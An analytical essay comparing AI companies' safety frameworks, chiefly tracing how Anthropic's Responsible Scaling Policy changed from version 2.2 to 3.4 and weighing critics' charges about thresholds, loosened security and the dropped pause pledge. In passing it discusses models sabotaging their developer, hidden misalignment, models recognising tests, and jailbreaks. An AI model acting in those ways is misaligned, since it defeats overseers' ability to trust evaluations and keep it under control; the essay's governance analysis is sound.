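The three-point difference is small, though. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25 or 50 percent, and a few such disagreements could reverse the ranking. Their scores are stronger evidence that both frameworks leave out a great deal than that Meta's is better than Amazon's.

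SaferAI measures how fully and firmly a framework describes good risk management, while The Midas Project assesses it only against what the companies promised in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues say they don't assess whether a company's processes are well designed, so a company could set a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model and still score well for having defined it.

SaferAI also considered nothing outside the frameworks, so the Nova Premier evaluation did not affect Amazon's score. The evaluation came five months too late to affect The Midas Project's grades.

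### Has Amazon updated the framework?

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year and update it as necessary. Amazon's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*, published in October 2025 under an international reporting scheme, still relied on the framework's thresholds and cited the Nova Premier evaluation as an example of its testing. A December 2025 copy of METR's list of published frameworks, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, has a "last updated" entry for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not for Amazon.

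Amazon's first annual review of the framework was due by February 2026, and there is no known revision. Amazon may have kept its promise by reviewing the framework and deciding to change nothing. It did not promise to publish the outcome of a review, so outsiders may be unable to tell whether one took place.

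## Anthropic's policy: the highest grade and a long critique

Anthropic received the highest grade from both The Midas Project (B-) and SaferAI (34 percent). But on 8 July 2025, The Midas Project published Jack Kelly's *How Anthropic's AI Safety Framework Misses the Mark*, a long critique of the company's framework. Kelly argued that Anthropic had set its thresholds too high, weakened the policy with last-minute changes, and written it in unclear language.

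He was writing about version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect eight weeks earlier. Anthropic replaced it with a complete rewrite in February 2026, so readers can now compare his charges with both the text he criticised and what the company did next.

### How the policy worked in 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline for every model. ASL-3 added protection against persistent attempts at misuse and against theft of the model weights by criminals, terrorists and corporate spies. ASL-4 would protect the weights against hostile states, but Anthropic had not yet written it.

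The policy had four main thresholds, two for weapons and two for AI research. Anthropic had to show that a model was far enough below each one. If it could not, it had to increase protection as though the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic announced its first ASL-3 protections on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The company's most capable model was therefore already above the baseline by the time Kelly's article came out.

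### A thousandfold rise in a year

Kelly called two of the thresholds astronomical. One concerns models that speed up AI research. A model would cross this threshold if it could cause the "effective compute" of the world's most capable model to rise about 1000-fold in a year.

Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with improvements in method. If a new technique makes a model perform as well as one trained with ten times the computation, effective compute has risen tenfold, even though the amount of computation used is the same.

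Anthropic derived the figure from past progress. It estimated that between 2018 and 2024 the computation used to train leading models grew 4.2-fold a year, better algorithms contributed another factor of 2.8, and improvements made after training contributed a factor of 3. Multiplied together, these come to about 35-fold a year. Two years of progress at that rate is 35 × 35, or 1225, which Anthropic rounded to 1000 and used as the threshold for a single year.

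That makes the threshold less extreme than it sounds, because an ordinary year already brought a 35-fold rise. It is still high, since a 500-fold rise, which would fit about 21 months of progress into 12, would not meet it. The number is also uncertain, because Anthropic called the factor of 3 an informal estimate. The same calculation gives about 550 with a factor of 2 and about 2200 with a factor of 4.

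Anthropic could also act on a projected rise, which matters because a company that waited to observe a thousandfold rise would add its safeguards after the acceleration had happened.

### From new biologists to a state weapons team

Kelly's other example was the upper weapons threshold. A model would cross it if it could help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team.

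A wide range of capabilities falls below that. For example, a model might help five recent PhDs design a pathogen far worse than they could have managed alone, though short of what the best state programme could do. Anthropic would have to apply ASL-3, because the lower weapons threshold covers significant help to people with only a basic technical education. But it would not have to protect the weights against a government that targeted the company specifically. Anthropic left such governments out of ASL-3, reasoning that further testing should confirm that the model would not meaningfully add to their ability to do harm. That is plausible for the strongest state programmes but less so for a middling one.

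Anthropic's lower threshold compares what attackers could do with the model to what they could do with online resources from 2023. The baseline is therefore fixed, unlike the shifting one in Amazon's equivalent threshold.

### Was there really nothing in between?

Kelly claimed that no further safeguards would be required below these two thresholds. For biological weapons he was right, if "further" means beyond the ASL-3 protections that Anthropic had just activated, because the next step after those was the threshold he complained about.

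He overstated his case on AI research. Anthropic had a lower threshold there, for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would need ASL-3 security, which was already in place for Opus 4, and a written "affirmative case" that identified the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them to an acceptable level. The affirmative case is a real additional requirement, but Anthropic would judge whether its own argument succeeded.

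Kelly could have said more about cyberattacks. In version 2.2, Anthropic set no threshold for them and promised only continued assessment. The main table of thresholds in the July 2026 version still has no threshold for them.

### The changes before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's change log records two revisions in the eight weeks before it released Opus 4.

On 31 March 2025, Anthropic added the upper weapons threshold and split its AI research threshold into two. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. The promise would have required it to settle its ASL-4 tests before it had an ASL-3 model. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and that it made more sense to reconsider the whole list of thresholds at each upgrade. Its website described the update as minor and mentioned the new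 commitment to reconsider the thresholds, but Anthropic disclosed the dropped promise only in the policy itself.

The revision of 14 May, eight days before the release, concerned theft by employees. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people ASL-3 security must stop. It now excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. Because the definition depends only on access, an unskilled insider with the right permissions counts as sophisticated. Critics pointed out at the time that outsiders did not know how many employees this covered.

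Anthropic defended the change by citing the dangers ASL-3 is meant to address. For weapons, it feared that large numbers of people would use an unguarded model, and it thought a jailbreak, a trick that lets anyone get around the safeguards, was a more likely cause than theft. For AI research, it feared that a model would sabotage the company from within, which requires no theft. The argument about research is sound, but the one about weapons has a gap. A single employee who stole the weights and posted them online would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model.

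These facts support Kelly's charge. Anthropic loosened a security standard eight days before announcing that it had met the standard. Nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have failed the stricter version.

### Unclear language

Several passages in version 2.2 also support this charge. Anthropic described the upper weapons threshold as substantial help to a state programme that already has expert teams, but in an appendix described it as help to entry-level biologists. For the lower threshold, it kept a confidential list of the specific abilities that would trigger stronger safeguards. Secrecy is reasonable because the list could guide an attacker, but it also prevents the public from checking the result. Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, the chief executive or the officer in charge of the policy would decide what it meant.

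Anthropic has since confirmed part of the complaint. In early 2026 it described its research threshold as AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers told the company that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers, which are very different because doubling productivity does not necessarily double progress. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant the pace of progress. In July it revised the threshold again and admitted that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

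### What became of the promise to pause

In version 2.2, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not provide, Anthropic could use temporary measures that were just as protective. If those failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place.

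Anthropic qualified this in a footnote. If a competitor crossed or was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to act. This resembles Google's condition about what other companies do, but Anthropic's comes with these duties.

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer includes the pledge to pause alone. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, justifies the change by the same collective-action problem that was behind Google's condition, and adds that a developer that stops alone loses its ability to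 do safety research at the frontier.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which require a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the new threshold for automated research. In one, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the other, it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make a strong case for its safety. In that case, Anthropic must at least match them.

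If a careless competitor is one month behind, neither promise applies. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, but it doesn't have to. The old footnote could also have let it continue in this case, so the practical difference between the policies is smaller than it seemed from the headlines. The difference is largest when nobody knows how far along the competitors are, because Anthropic previously had to pause unless it invoked an exception, and now it may proceed unless it has evidence that it should wait.

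*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, confirms that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment but stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz gave Anthropic some credit for candour, writing that openly abandoning a commitment is better than silently breaking it later, and especially better than changing the policy just before a release.

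The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index criticised safety frameworks that had "weak teeth". Its reviewers found that three of Anthropic's rivals had weakened their pause pledges too. Anthropic's own documents confirm that it weakened its pledge.

### The thresholds today

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Model helps people with basic technical training make weapons | ASL-3 required | Anthropic will maintain or improve ASL-3 |
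| Model gives expert teams abilities they lack | ASL-4 expected, but not yet written | Protections as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses; security against well-resourced attackers only recommended to the industry |
| Model automates an entry-level researcher | ASL-3 security and an affirmative case | No such threshold; Anthropic reports on the risk of sabotage once sabotage is plausible |
| Model dramatically accelerates AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Security research projects, close monitoring of AI development, and published reports with outside review |

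The upper weapons threshold is arguably lower than before. A model now crosses it if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to make a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19. Replacing one specialist takes less capability than matching a whole state programme. But crossing the threshold now has milder consequences, and neither weapons threshold covers radiological or nuclear weapons any longer.

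The threshold for AI research no longer uses the number 1000 but keeps the idea behind it. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic gives the example of a rise from 9-fold to 81-fold a year, which uses the same squaring that produced the figure Kelly objected to. In July the company added that it would not count a case in which AI dramatically sped up research but other factors held the overall pace steady. Anyone who thought the old threshold was too high would object to this one for the same reason.

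### How Anthropic applied them

Kelly's claim left out the lower research threshold, which became relevant within months. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not fully automate an entry-level researcher, but said that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, which covered much of what an affirmative case would have required.

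Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold. This looks like the pattern Kelly had complained about, though on a larger scale. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for the change for about a year, which is evidence for a more innocent explanation. But he also acknowledged that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* by The Midas Project's Brittney Gallagher. He did not believe that Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

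Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) applied the new policy to Mythos 5 and other models. Anthropic argued that severe hidden misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, the company thought its precautions were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also warned that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make good test results less reassuring.

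In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times report, said Anthropic had activated part of the RSP ahead of its stock market listing. If that part was the threshold for automated research, AI progress would have reached a version of Kelly's astronomical threshold sixteen months after he wrote. This second-hand summary is not enough evidence to determine whether that happened.

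### Is openness worth more than a promise?

In the online debate about version 3, one defender argued that the new policy does more good than a promise to pause unilaterally. When a company publishes the risks of its models, says what the whole industry would need to do, and invites outsiders to criticise its reasoning, the defender argued, it helps to build auditing and legislation that could bind every company, which merely pausing would not do. Karnofsky's remark about pressure supports this argument, because a company is more likely to report a danger candidly if doing so doesn't oblige it to shut down.

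Others in the debate felt misled, because Anthropic employees had repeatedly told them that the policy bound the company, and they had relied on this when deciding how far to trust Anthropic. Candour is also less useful if it has no consequences. Under the old policy, a bad test result triggered an obligation. Now Anthropic must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risk, and its own executives decide whether the explanation is good enough. If the case depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees aspects of Anthropic's governance, must also approve it.

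Anthropic must seek outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge the conclusions, or when the Trust asks for a review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reported in October 2026 that METR had already questioned the methods in Anthropic's risk report, while agreeing that the risk was low. He also relayed a defence by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who cited the delayed release of Mythos and strict filters on biology questions as sacrifices the company had made for safety. These examples show that Anthropic sometimes holds back without a binding pledge, but outsiders can't use them to predict when it will do so again.

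### Two frameworks, one of them enforceable

Gallagher gave The Midas Project's view of version 3 of the RSP in 2026. She called the earlier RSP the strongest safety commitment that any frontier AI company had made, and wrote that it failed "not because its requirements were wrong, but because they applied to Anthropic alone". Kelly had argued that its requirements were too weak. Both could be right, since the strongest policy in the industry could still be too weak. But Kelly's criticisms imply that Anthropic should write a better policy, while Gallagher wanted standards that companies do not write for themselves.

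Her most serious complaint is about how Anthropic complies with California's Senate Bill 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed RSP remains voluntary. Anthropic confirms in version 3.4 that it handles the law's definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. By her account, California can therefore hold Anthropic only to the less detailed framework, and an auditor checking whether the company had followed it would probably find that it had.
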